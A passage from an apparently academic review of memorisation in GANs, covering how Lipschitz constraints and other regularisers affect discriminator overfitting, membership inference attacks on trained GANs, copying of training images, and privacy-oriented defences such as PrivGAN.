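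The discriminator's gradient then pulls generated samples towards individual training images. It gets steeper as a sample approaches one of them, because the discriminator still has to score the two differently over a shorter distance. The generator's update averages the gradients over a batch, so one very steep gradient can outweigh the others and move many samples towards the same training image. Thanh-Tung and colleagues offer this as an explanation of mode collapse, but it would also produce copies of training images.

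### What a slope limit leaves possible

A Lipschitz cap stops the slope from exploding, but different photographs are usually too far apart for it to prevent separation. The following critic is 1-Lipschitz and memorises a whole dataset $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$f(v)=\max\big(0,\; r-\min_i\|v-x_i\|\big).$$

A 1-Lipschitz discriminator can score $r$ at every training image and 0 at every image further than $r$ from all of them. If unseen images lie at least 10 units from the nearest training image, setting $r=10$ gives training images a score of 10 and unseen images a score of 0. Subtracting 5 from every score and applying a sigmoid then gives training images a 99.3% probability of being real and unseen images a 0.7% probability.

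A cap of $K=0.01$ would shrink the score gap between training and unseen images to 0.1, but every training image would still score above every unseen one. An attacker who ranks images by score would therefore tell them apart just as well.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues make the same objection to the one-centred penalty. If the discriminator's slope is 1 along the whole line between two images, their scores can differ by the distance between them, and in high dimensions that distance is almost always much greater than 1.

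### The trade-off between distinguishing and generalising

Whether a real discriminator comes close to this critic depends on which functions its network can compute. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) analyse this in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*. For a set $\mathcal F$ of possible critics, they define the distance that a GAN minimises as

$$d_{\mathcal F}(p,q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_p f-\mathbb E_q f\big).$$

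If $\mathcal F$ contains every 1-Lipschitz function, this is the Wasserstein distance. A larger set can detect more differences between two distributions, but it can also fit random variation in a finite sample. The Rademacher complexity $R_m(\mathcal F)$ measures this capacity to fit randomness by how well the functions in $\mathcal F$ can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ on $m$ samples.

Suppose a generator comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest distance to the training set that its network can reach, and no critic's output exceeds $\Delta$ in size. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its distance to the true distribution exceeds the lowest possible by at most

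$$2R_m(\mathcal F)+2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}}+\epsilon.$$

The size of the generator does not appear in this bound. The size of the critic set determines how fast the bound shrinks, with each row measured in that set's own distance:

| Critics allowed | Error with $m$ training images in $d$ dimensions |
|---|---|
| A single ReLU unit with bounded weights | Shrinks like $m^{-1/2}$ |
| All functions with bounded slope and output | Shrinks like $m^{-1/d}$ |
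| All continuous functions with bounded output | Does not shrink |

A Lipschitz bound alone moves a critic from the third row to the second, where the number of images needed still grows exponentially with the dimension. Most of the improvement has to come from the network's limited size.

Zhang and colleagues prove that even the single-unit set gives a distance of exactly zero only when two distributions are identical. Small critics can still miss large differences. Arora and colleagues show that a critic with $p$ parameters cannot distinguish, with accuracy $\epsilon$, the full distribution from a fixed collection of roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. A generator that only replays such a collection would therefore look perfect to the critic at that accuracy, even if the critic saw more real data. The size of the collection depends only logarithmically on the critic's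 Lipschitz constant with respect to its weights.

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, regard the same insensitivity as an advantage. A critic that barely distinguishes the true distribution from the training sample is slow to push the generator towards the sample. Both views can be right, since a small critic would slow memorisation and also fail to detect it.

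Zhang and colleagues suggest that an existing bound on the complexity of neural networks may explain the success of spectral normalisation. The bound depends on the product of the layers' spectral norms and not directly on the number of parameters. However, it only applies to very large datasets. Consider a fully connected critic with eight layers, all of spectral norm 1, and CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between −1 and 1, whose typical length is about 28. Even if the weights are as favourable as the theorem allows when measured from zero, the bound requires about 60 million training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

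### Value surfaces on two Gaussians

Thanh-Tung and colleagues tested how the penalties affect overfitting by training small discriminators on samples from two Gaussian distributions, for which they could calculate the ideal discriminator exactly. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 10,000 iterations. They then plotted the scores over the whole space:

| Penalty, with weight 1 | Learned scores |
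|---|---|
| None | Overfit the samples, even with a larger sample |
| Zero-centred, at the real and generated samples only | Overfit in much the same way |
| One-centred, between real and generated samples | Smoother than with no penalty |
| Zero-centred, between real and generated samples | Closest to the ideal discriminator |

The second row covers penalties like R1 and R2. The lookup table above incurs almost no penalty of this kind, because it is flat at every sample and steep only between samples.

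The argument for a zero-centred penalty between the samples starts from the ideal discriminator, whose output approaches ½ everywhere as the generator improves, so its gradient shrinks to zero throughout the region the data occupy. The difference between the scores of two points is the gradient added up along any path between them, so pushing the gradient towards 0 along the path also pushes the scores together. Thanh-Tung and colleagues apply the penalty along straight lines between random pairs of samples, and acknowledge that these lines may leave the region where the data lie.

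Suppose a training image and a generated image lie 30 units apart and the raw score rises steadily from $-a$ to $a$ between them. With the standard loss and a one-centred penalty at $\lambda=10$, the best $a$ is about 15, and the discriminator assigns the training image a probability above 99.9999% of being real. With a zero-centred penalty at the same weight, the best $a$ is about 2.2 and the probability is about 90%. At $\lambda=100$ the probability falls to about 67%. The zero-centred penalty reduces the discriminator's confidence about a remembered image without removing it, and a very large $\lambda$ would leave the discriminator unable to distinguish real images from generated ones.

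The paper is inconsistent about whether the one-centred penalty improves generalisation. Its summary table lists the penalty as giving no improvement, but the discussion of the Gaussian experiment concludes that it does help, though it can't help much in high dimensions.

On MNIST, with five discriminator updates per generator update, only the GAN with the new penalty learned anything within 10,000 iterations, and it produced recognisable digits after 1,000. On ImageNet, the new penalty gave consistently higher Inception Scores than the penalty at the samples only, and both did much better than WGAN-GP. These experiments use plots, samples and Inception Scores to assess generalisation, so they do not measure how differently the discriminator treats training images and unseen ones.

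### A thousand digits

Gulrajani and colleagues tested whether a constrained critic overfits by training large WGANs on 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits, one with weight clipping and one with the gradient penalty. They tracked the critic's estimate of the Wasserstein distance on the training digits and on validation digits. The two estimates diverged under both methods, so neither constraint prevented the critic from overfitting.

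With the gradient penalty, the estimate on the training digits slowly rose while the estimate on the validation digits fell. The critic was getting better at separating its own 1,000 digits from generated ones, but it increasingly treated unseen real digits like generated ones. Gulrajani and colleagues conclude that the critic was overfitting faster than the generator, and they warn that once this happens, the critic's loss is no longer a reliable measure of sample quality. They designed the test to provoke overfitting by using only 1,000 images and a large network.

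### BigGAN

The best-known evidence at full scale comes from BigGAN, which Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) describe in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They trained it on ImageNet with class labels, the hinge loss and spectral normalisation in both networks. At 128 by 128 pixels it improved the best published FID from 18.65 to 7.4. The discriminator had 88 million parameters, about 70 for each training image, so it was far from the conditions under which the theory guarantees generalisation.

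#### Collapse despite spectral normalisation

Larger batches and wider networks improved the images but made training collapse. The starting design was stable for a million iterations with batches of up to 1,024 images. It collapsed after 732,000 iterations with batches of 2,048, and after about 295,000 when each layer was also 50% wider. The final design collapsed after about 165,000. Image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations, and Brock and colleagues reported scores from models saved just before the collapse.

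They looked for the cause in the singular values of the weight matrices before normalisation. In the generator, the largest singular value of a few layers, typically the first, grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. Holding these values down did not prevent collapse. In the discriminator, the values were noisy and spiked repeatedly, which suggested that some batches disturbed it strongly. Brock and colleagues therefore added the R1 penalty. They swept its strength from 0.001 to 10 and also tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of the discriminator's final features during training:

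| Added to the discriminator | Sudden collapse | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | About 99 |
| R1, strength 1 | No | 20% lower |
| R1, strength 10 | No | 55 (45% lower) |
| Dropout of 20% of the last features | No | 70 |

A strength of 1 was the lowest in the sweep that prevented collapse. Orthogonal regularisation and a penalty on large weights had similar effects, stabilising training only with a substantial loss of quality. Brock and colleagues got their best results by using weaker constraints and stopping training before it collapsed.

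#### 98% against 50–55%

The discriminator's loss approached zero during training, which made the researchers suspect memorisation. To test this, they measured how often discriminators that had not collapsed classified real images correctly. Accuracy was consistently above 98% on the ImageNet training set but between 50% and 55% on the validation set, about what guessing would give. Validation accuracy was in this range whichever regulariser they used.

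R1 at strength 10 thus reduced the Inception Score by almost half without making the discriminator any better at recognising unseen images. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold an image's score falls, so a stronger penalty might still have narrowed the difference between the discriminator's scores for training and validation images without changing these percentages.

Brock and colleagues do not regard this as a fault, because they think the discriminator's role is "not explicitly to generalize" and it only has to distil the training data and provide a useful learning signal for the generator. That position is reasonable if image quality is the only goal and the developer discards the discriminator. It is harder to defend if other people might gain access to the discriminator, because its scores separate training images from unseen ones.

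#### Memorisation as a cause of collapse

Memorisation might also explain the spikes in the discriminator's singular values. The hinge loss gives no gradient for confidently correct scores, so a discriminator that has memorised almost all the training images gets nearly all its gradients from generated images, and those gradients push its scores down. Eventually it misclassifies many real images at once and receives a large correction, which appears as a spike.

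The remedies this explanation suggests did not work:

- The Wasserstein loss never stops providing gradients, but training with it became unstable within a few thousand iterations, even with gradient penalties.
- Widening the hinge loss's margin up to threefold, so that more images contribute, neither prevented collapse nor reduced the noise.
- A smaller discriminator or dropout, either of which should limit memorisation, made the results worse.

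Brock and colleagues also froze one network shortly before a collapse and continued training the other. When they froze the generator, the discriminator remained stable and its loss slowly fell towards zero. When they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed immediately and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. A discriminator that stops learning therefore endangers training much more than one that overfits.

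### How much reaches the generator

Brock and colleagues checked whether BigGAN's generator had copied training images by finding the training images nearest to its samples, both in pixel space and in the features of pretrained classifiers. The neighbours were visibly different from the samples. The generator also produced convincing intermediate images when the researchers interpolated between two inputs, which a generator that only stored images would not do.

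Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, argue that looking up nearest neighbours is not enough. In pixel space, simply flipping an image left to right can hide a copy. Their test works in the opposite direction. For a real image $y$, an optimiser searches for the random input $z$ whose output is closest to it:

$$\min_z \|G(z)-y\|^2.$$

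The method compares the generator's median error in reproducing training images with its median error in reproducing validation images. If the generator has memorised its training images, it can reproduce them more accurately than unseen ones. The gap is the median validation error minus the median training error, divided by the median validation error. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the full distributions of errors to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

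The tests included three ordinary GANs, one of them with the zero-centred penalty of Mescheder and colleagues. For comparison, Webster and colleagues also tested generators that learn by reconstructing training images. GLO has no discriminator and ties each training image to a fixed random input. The autoencoder GAN combines reconstruction with a discriminator. These are the gaps on face photographs for training sets of four sizes:

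| Generator | 128 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 26,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLO | 97% | 76% | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| Autoencoder GAN | 90% | 27% | 16% | 1.9% |
| DCGAN | – | – | – | 1.8% |
| Progressive GAN | – | – | – | 2.2% |
| GAN with zero-centred penalty | – | – | – | 0.7% |

The statistical test detected memorisation in every case with 8,192 images or fewer and in none with 26,000. FID did not reveal the memorisation in GLO. Webster and colleagues could not train the ordinary GANs on the small sets, so the effect of dataset size is visible only for the other two types.

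DCGAN has no Lipschitz constraint and also showed no detectable gap, so such a constraint can't explain why the ordinary GANs didn't copy here. The generator's indirect access to the training data, together with a fairly large dataset, was apparently enough to prevent copying.

The test compares whole distributions of errors, so it would not detect a generator that had copied only a handful of its 26,000 training faces. The search also fails often for some networks. With the zero-centred GAN, it found a plausible match for only 68% of training images, although ten restarts raised this to 98%. Webster and colleagues add that a generator can leak information without reproducing any photograph. When they trained the zero-centred GAN on pictures of towers, its output included recognisable images of the Eiffel Tower.

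### More data and less training

Yang and E offer a theory of why dataset size matters. They study a simplified GAN in which the generator can produce any probability density, and the discriminator is a basic ReLU model with a penalty on its size. If the discriminator trains much faster than the generator, the distance between the generated and true distributions after training time $t$ on $n$ examples is at most

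$$\frac{A}{\sqrt t}+\frac{B\,t}{\sqrt n},$$

where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on $t$ or $n$. The first term is the training error, which falls over time. The second is the generalisation gap, which can grow steadily as the generator starts to follow the accidents of the sample. With 100 times as much data, training can run ten times as long before the second term reaches the same size.

The best stopping time is proportional to $n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and the error bound is then proportional to $n^{-1/6}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 64 times as many examples, whatever the dimension. If training continues indefinitely, the generated distribution converges to the training set itself, despite the penalty on the discriminator. In this model, regularising the discriminator slows memorisation, but only early stopping avoids it. A real generator has a limited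 architecture and may be unable to reproduce its training set, so the long-run result shows a risk in the objective more than it predicts how any particular GAN will behave.

BigGAN's results on a larger dataset are consistent with this. Brock and colleagues also trained it on 292 million images from JFT-300M, an internal Google collection about two hundred times the size of ImageNet. Training remained stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations without the heavy regularisation that ImageNet required, and results kept improving with larger networks, which had not helped on ImageNet. Brock and colleagues did not report the discriminator's scores on JFT-300M training and validation images, so it is unknown whether the discriminator memorised less.

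## What attacks recover from constrained GANs

A discriminator can obey a Lipschitz constraint and still score its training images above unseen ones. The size of this gap depends on the trained network, and researchers have measured it by attacking trained GANs. *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* provides the most direct comparison, reporting attacks on one GAN design trained with weight clipping, spectral normalisation, a gradient penalty or no constraint.

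### One GAN design, with and without constraints

The experiments used DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, trained for 400 passes through each of two datasets. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains 13,233 photographs of faces, a random half of which were used for training. The other dataset contains small image patches of breast tissue with invasive ductal carcinoma (IDC), a cancer, with 22,383 for training and 14,157 held out.

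The attacker has a copy of the discriminator and a pool of training and held-out images. The attacker scores each image with the discriminator and classifies it as a training image if the score exceeds a threshold. The table gives the resulting AUC and the generalisation gap.

| Loss | Constraint | AUC, faces | Gap, faces | AUC, tissue | Gap, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.729 | 0.581 | 0.531 | 0.138 |
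| Original | Weight clipping | 0.501 | 0.113 | 0.502 | 0.053 |
| Original | Spectral normalisation | 0.506 | 0.106 | 0.508 | 0.124 |
| Original | Gradient penalty | Failed to train | – | Failed to train | – |
| Wasserstein | None | Failed to train | – | Failed to train | – |
| Wasserstein | Weight clipping | 0.512 | 0.042 | 0.513 | 0.045 |
| Wasserstein | Spectral normalisation | 0.505 | 0.017 | 0.507 | 0.013 |
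| Wasserstein | Gradient penalty | 0.503 | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.017 |

On faces, the unconstrained discriminator scores a random training image above a random unseen one 73% of the time, an AUC of 0.73. With any of the constraints, the AUC falls to about 0.5, which is chance. With pools of this size, random guessing would still give AUCs about 0.005 away from 0.5 on faces and 0.003 away on tissue. Most of the constrained results on faces are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, though the clipped Wasserstein critic is slightly above chance on tissue. The paper reports one figure per setting, so it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs.

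The constraints didn't seem to reduce image quality. With the original loss, the Inception Score on faces was 3.07 without a constraint, 3.10 with spectral normalisation and 3.11 with clipping. The score is a poor measure of face quality because its classifier was trained on photographs of general objects. The researchers judged the spectrally normalised faces to be better than the clipped ones, although the clipped ones scored higher.

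The attack barely worked on tissue patches even without a constraint, so there was little leakage to remove. The researchers attribute this to the patches' similarity. The standard deviation of the red channel is 0.085 for tissue and 0.249 for faces, so they infer that a single patch influences the trained network less than a single face does.

Another attack on the face GANs had no access to the discriminator. The attacker knew 30% of the training images and 30% of the held-out ones, and used them to train an imitation discriminator. The attack's AUC was 0.549 for the unconstrained GAN, 0.502 with clipping and 0.497 with spectral normalisation. Here too, most of the unconstrained GAN's leakage had come from the discriminator.

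### A theorem about a different property

The paper proves that $\varepsilon$-differential privacy (DP with $\delta=0$) implies stability, and that stability limits the generalisation gap. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training record changes its expected loss on any record by at most a small amount.

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Let $\ell(S)$ be the expected loss on some fixed record after training on dataset $S$, and let $S'$ differ from $S$ by one record. Differential privacy gives $\ell(S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\ell(S')$, so

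$$\ell(S)-\ell(S')\le(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\ell(S')\le e^{\varepsilon}-1.$$

The generalisation gap is the difference between the loss on a record inside the training set and the loss on one outside it. All the records come from the same distribution, so on average this difference equals the effect of swapping one record into the training set, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$.

At $\varepsilon=1$ this limit is 1.72, which is uninformative because two losses between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. The limit becomes informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $\log 2\approx0.69$, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ it is 0.105. Applying the privacy inequality to both an event and its complement gives a tighter limit of $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, or 0.46 at $\varepsilon=1$.

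The losses in the experiments also do not satisfy the theorem's condition. The logarithm in the original loss falls without limit as the discriminator's score approaches 0, and a Wasserstein critic's score has no upper or lower limit.

Under a second theorem, the probability that the gap exceeds $t$ is at most $2\exp(-2t^2/(m\varepsilon^2))$, where $m$ is the number of training records. This bound weakens as the dataset grows, though one would expect it to tighten. With about 6,600 faces and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on the probability of a gap above 1 is 1.94, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

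The larger difficulty is that none of the GANs in the table were trained with differential privacy. To connect the theorem to them, the researchers "infer", but do not prove, that Lipschitz constraints make training stable. This is false in general. A counterexample is the 1-Lipschitz critic that memorises a dataset by scoring $r$ at every training image. Replacing one training image lowers the score at that image from $r$ to 0 if the others are further than $r$ away. With $r=10$, replacing a single record changes a score by 10, however large the dataset is. Gradient descent may not find such a critic, so constrained training could still be stable in practice, but the evidence for that comes from the attack results, not the theorem.

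### How far to trust the comparison

The paper reports its learning rates inconsistently. According to the main text, the unconstrained GAN used 0.0004 and all the others used 0.0002, so the unconstrained GAN may have overfitted more because it trained faster. According to the appendix, every GAN with the original loss used 0.0004. In that case the weight-clipped and unconstrained GANs had identical optimiser settings, which makes their comparison fair. The GAN with spectral normalisation still differed, because its optimiser ran without momentum.

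Two failed runs also limit the conclusions. The gradient penalty did not train with the original loss on either dataset, although Miyato and colleagues had trained that combination successfully on CIFAR-10. The table has no evidence about gradient penalties under that loss. The unconstrained Wasserstein critic failed too, so the Wasserstein half of the table has no baseline. With the gradient penalty, this critic leaked little (AUC 0.503), but without a baseline one cannot tell how much of that is due to the penalty.

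The gaps are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying a Wasserstein critic's scores by 0.1 makes its gap ten times smaller but leaves the AUC unchanged, since the AUC depends only on how the images rank. In the table, the clipped Wasserstein critic has a smaller gap on faces than the clipped discriminator with the original loss (0.042 against 0.113) but a higher AUC.

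The AUCs of the constrained GANs also cannot rule out serious leakage about a few records. On LFW, an attack that exposed 1% of the members, about 66 photographs, could still have an AUC of 0.505. Measuring the TPR at a low FPR would have settled this, but the paper instead reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. An attacker who called every face a member would get an F1 score of 0.667, higher than the attack scored on any of the GANs.

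Spectral normalisation does not always bring the AUC close to 0.5. BigGAN uses it, but an attacker who guessed that every image its discriminator classified as real was a training image would have an AUC of about 0.73, based on the discriminator's accuracy on training and validation images. This is about the same as for the unconstrained GAN on LFW. BigGAN is much larger than the small DCGAN and uses a different loss, so the two results don't conflict, but a developer cannot assume that the DCGAN result will hold for other models.

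### Why a small gap can still leak

*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* challenges the use of the generalisation gap as a measure of leakage. It tests the attack that Hayes and colleagues introduced on GANs trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The experiments vary the strength of the discriminator and include the paper's own MIMGAN, a GAN designed to reduce the information that generated samples carry about the training data.

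| GAN | Gap | Overlap of scores, $\rho$ | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong discriminator | 0.55 | 0.50 | 60.4% |
| Strong discriminator | 0.15 | 0.66 | 54.4% |
| Mild discriminator | 0.03 | 0.86 | 31.9% |
| MIMGAN, strongest setting | 0.04 | 0.99 | 11.3% |

Cutting the gap from 0.55 to 0.15 reduced the attack's accuracy by only six percentage points. The last two GANs have almost the same gap, but the attack did three times better than guessing on one and barely better on the other.

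The gap is only the difference between average scores, whereas the attack depends on how much the two sets of scores overlap. Suppose training images score about 0.53 and unseen ones about 0.50. If the scores in each group vary by only 0.001, the attacker can separate the groups perfectly, but if they vary by 0.3, the gap is almost useless. MIMGAN spreads the scores out in this way without narrowing the gap.

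The researchers propose measuring the overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

$$\rho=\int\sqrt{p_0(s)\,p_1(s)}\,ds,$$

where $p_1$ is the distribution of scores for members and $p_0$ for non-members. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. It also limits the best possible attack based on a single score. If half the records are members, $\rho=0.86$ means that the best attacker is wrong between 24% and 43% of the time, and $\rho=0.99$ means between 43% and 49.5%.

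The coefficient is a better summary than the gap but, like the AUC, it can miss leakage that affects only a few members. If 1% of members have scores that no non-member has, and the rest are indistinguishable from non-members, $\rho$ is still 0.995.

In the same test, reducing the discriminator's capacity without a Lipschitz constraint lowered the attack's accuracy from 60% to 32%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

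### Stronger attacks on the discriminator

Hayes and colleagues had already attacked DCGAN on the same face dataset with far more success. They trained it on a random tenth of LFW, about 1,300 images, and measured accuracy as the share of the attacker's top-scoring guesses that were in the training set. After 250 passes through the data, the attack was 100% accurate. It also reached 100% on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and 95% on retina scans of patients with diabetic eye disease, where guessing would give 20%.

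A smaller training set makes overfitting more likely, which may explain part of the difference from the AUC of 0.729. But Hayes and colleagues report that attacks with access to the discriminator remained close to 100% successful whatever the size of the training set. The unconstrained GAN in the 2019 comparison therefore leaked less than similar GANs in other studies, so it was a relatively easy test for the constraints.

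They also tried two defences on LFW. Weight normalisation applied to every layer of both networks, and dropout randomly switched off half of the discriminator's connections during training. The figures show how much better than guessing the attack did, for GANs trained on the 10 or 500 people with the most photographs:

| Defence | 10 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Weight normalisation | 88% | 46% |
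| Dropout | 70% | 23% |

Weight normalisation barely protected the data and often made training unstable. This is little evidence about Lipschitz constraints, because the version tested learns the length of each unit's weights separately from their direction, so it does not limit how much a layer can stretch its input. Dropout protected the data better, but it also slowed training, so some of the protection may have come from the discriminator having less time to memorise.

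One GAN in the same study, BEGAN, leaked much less despite having no Lipschitz constraint. Its discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, and its training loss depends on how well it reconstructs real and generated images. The attack was 62% accurate on a tenth of LFW, compared with 100% for DCGAN, and only 19% accurate on CIFAR-10. Changing the discriminator's task can therefore limit leakage, as a Lipschitz constraint can.

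#### Comparing each image with itself

All of these attacks apply the same threshold to every image. This is inefficient because some images get low scores from any discriminator. Training on an unusual photograph may raise its score, but a single threshold will miss it if it still scores below most unseen images.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used an attack called LiRA that avoids this. For each of three GAN architectures, they trained 256 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. About half of the models had therefore trained on any given image, and half had not. For each image, the attack works as follows:

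1. Collect the discriminator's loss on the image from the models that trained on it, and fit a bell curve to these losses.
2. Do the same for the models that did not train on it.
3. Measure the loss of the model under attack on the image, and call the image a member if the loss is more likely under the first curve than under the second. A stricter cut-off on the ratio of the two likelihoods lowers the false positive rate.

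At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified less than 30% of the GANs' training images, compared with 50% for diffusion models. Nasr and colleagues conclude that GANs are more private than diffusion models, but guessing would identify only 0.1% of members at that rate. If the attack identified close to 30% of the training images for one of the GANs, it would find about 7,500 of the 25,000 and wrongly flag about 25 other images.

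Two of the three architectures were BigGAN, which uses spectral normalisation, and StyleGAN, whose widely used second version trains with R1. The experiment includes no unconstrained version of either, so it cannot show whether the constraints reduced leakage. It does show why the 2019 comparison needs repeating with a better attack. LiRA requires training hundreds of models, but it uses information about individual images that a single threshold ignores. None of these studies applied it to the same GAN with and without a constraint.

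### What leaks through the generator

Developers rarely release the discriminator, so attacks on the generator matter more in practice. Hayes and colleagues trained a GAN on retina scans. An attack with access to its discriminator was 95% accurate, but an attack that used only generated images was 22% accurate, when guessing would give 20%. The second attack's accuracy rose to 81% when the attacker also knew 30% of the training scans and 30% of the scans not used for training. Someone who already holds part of a hospital's data could therefore learn a lot from the generator without access to the discriminator.

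*GAN-Leaks* describes an attack that needs no discriminator and no imitation of one. It assumes that a generator can reproduce its training images more closely than unseen ones. The attacker looks for the generated image closest to the query, and calls the query a member if the distance is small enough. How well this works depends on the attacker's access:

- An attacker who can only collect generated samples picks the nearest one.
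- An attacker who can choose the random input $z$ searches for the input whose output is nearest to the query.
- An attacker who also has the generator's weights can use its gradients to search more accurately.

Some images are easy for any generator to reproduce, such as a plain face against a plain background. The attack therefore trains a second GAN on other data and subtracts that GAN's distance to the query. A face that both generators reproduce well then doesn't count as evidence of membership. This calibration improved the attack in every setting.

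The attack on WGAN-GP had an AUC above 0.95 when the GAN was trained on up to 512 images from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, even though the attacker saw only generated samples. Progressive GAN, whose published version also uses the WGAN-GP loss, was just as vulnerable. The gradient penalty therefore doesn't prevent leakage when the training set is this small. The attack weakened as the training set grew, but it was still effective at 20,000 images when the attacker had the generator's weights. All the GANs leaked more when the training set included every photograph of each chosen person, as a real collection of patients or customers might.

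#### Patient records

GAN-Leaks also attacked GANs trained on tabular data, which is closer to how organisations use synthetic data. The data came from MIMIC-III, with each intensive-care patient's record converted to a list of 1,071 yes-or-no entries. WGAN-GP leaked more than MedGAN, a GAN designed for patient records, at every training set size. The attack using the generator's weights remained effective with up to 8,192 patients. MedGAN has a different architecture as well as a different loss, so the comparison does not show that the gradient penalty increased leakage, only that it did not make WGAN-GP safer than MedGAN.

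#### Better images, more leakage

Image quality complicates all of these comparisons. In the GAN-Leaks experiments on 20,000 faces, DCGAN was among the hardest to attack, although it had no Lipschitz constraint. It also produced worse images, with an FID of 35.4 compared with 24.3 for WGAN-GP and 14.9 for Progressive GAN. GAN-Leaks suggests that a poor generator reproduces some images badly whether or not they were in the training set, so its errors reveal less about membership.

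If a constraint makes training more successful, the generator can leak more than an unconstrained generator that trained badly. Isolating the constraint's own effect requires comparing constrained and unconstrained GANs with similar image quality, which is difficult because many of these GANs fail to reach the same quality without a constraint.

Near-copies of training images show a similar but looser pattern. Nasr and colleagues took pretrained GANs, generated about a million images from each, and counted how many CIFAR-10 training images appeared among them as near-copies. Two diffusion models are included for comparison:

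| Model | Training images copied | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM (diffusion) | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 232 | 3.2 |

WGAN-ALP uses the adversarial Lipschitz penalty. StyleGAN-ADA builds on StyleGAN2, which uses R1, and DiffBigGAN builds on BigGAN, which uses spectral normalisation. Some copying occurred under each of these constraints.

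StyleGAN-ADA, the best GAN, copied 150 images, while WGAN-ALP, the worst, copied 49. Copying did not consistently increase with quality, since DiffBigGAN copied fewer images than E2GAN despite a much better FID. The difference between StyleGAN-ADA and WGAN-ALP does not show that the adversarial penalty protects better than R1, because the models also differ in architecture, data augmentation and training length.

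Even 150 images are only 0.3% of the training set, so a test that compares median errors on training and unseen images would miss them. Some images are also much easier to memorise than others. A StyleGAN that Nasr and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10 copied 361 images, and 244 of these were among the 1,280 that their diffusion models had copied. If copying were random, they would expect about 10 in common. A measure that averages over the dataset therefore gives a poor picture of the risk to the most easily memorised images.

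### No single attack is enough

A low score for one attack may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong attack. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, tested this on synthetic tables from 9 generators and 57 datasets. Their attacker has only the synthetic records and a reference sample of other people's records from the same population, and does not know which generator produced the data.

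The study compared eight attacks that look for different signs of leakage. Some measure the distance from a person's record to the nearest synthetic record. Others compare how densely synthetic and reference records cluster around it. The most successful, the Data Plagiarism Index, calculates the ratio of synthetic to reference records among a record's nearest neighbours. A high ratio suggests that the generator has produced too many records close to that person's.

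Even this attack had the highest AUC in only 16.2% of the runs, and the highest TPR at an FPR of 10% in 19.1%. The scores from different attacks were often only weakly correlated, so one attack may easily detect a record that another misses. Combining several attacks gave a better average rank than any single attack, although the combinations were not always best.

The benchmark concerns the choice of attack, not the effect of Lipschitz constraints. For the 2019 comparison, it implies that a near-chance result from one simple attack on the discriminator's score is weak evidence of privacy. A stronger test would run several attacks on each constrained GAN and report the most successful one.

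### Training the generator to resist attacks

Lipschitz constraints affect leakage only as a side effect, but some researchers have changed the training objective to reduce it directly. *PrivGAN* (Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) splits the training data into $N$ random parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each. An extra network, the privacy discriminator, is trained to identify which generator made a given image. Each generator is trained to fool both its own discriminator and the privacy discriminator.

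Write $V_0$ for the original GAN objective and $D_p^i(x)$ for the probability that the privacy discriminator assigns to generator $i$. The objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{V_0(G_i,D_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log D_p^i(G_i(z))\big]\Big\}.$$

The discriminators maximise this objective and the generators minimise it. A generator that copied photographs from its own part of the data would be easy to identify, because the other generators never learned from those photographs. The second term penalises such copying, more strongly as $\lambda$ increases. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that, with optimal discriminators, the generators face a trade-off between matching their own part of the data and matching each other. With unlimited data, the parts all have the same distribution, so the trade-off disappears and the solution is the same as for an ordinary GAN.

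The GANs were trained on a tenth of each dataset, and their discriminators were attacked using Hayes and colleagues' method. For PrivGAN, which has several discriminators, the attacker used the highest score any of them gave an image. Random guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Dataset | Ordinary GAN | PrivGAN, $\lambda=0.1$ | PrivGAN, $\lambda=1$ | PrivGAN, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.7% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
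| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 52.7% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 9.5% |
| LFW | 72.4% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 15.4% |

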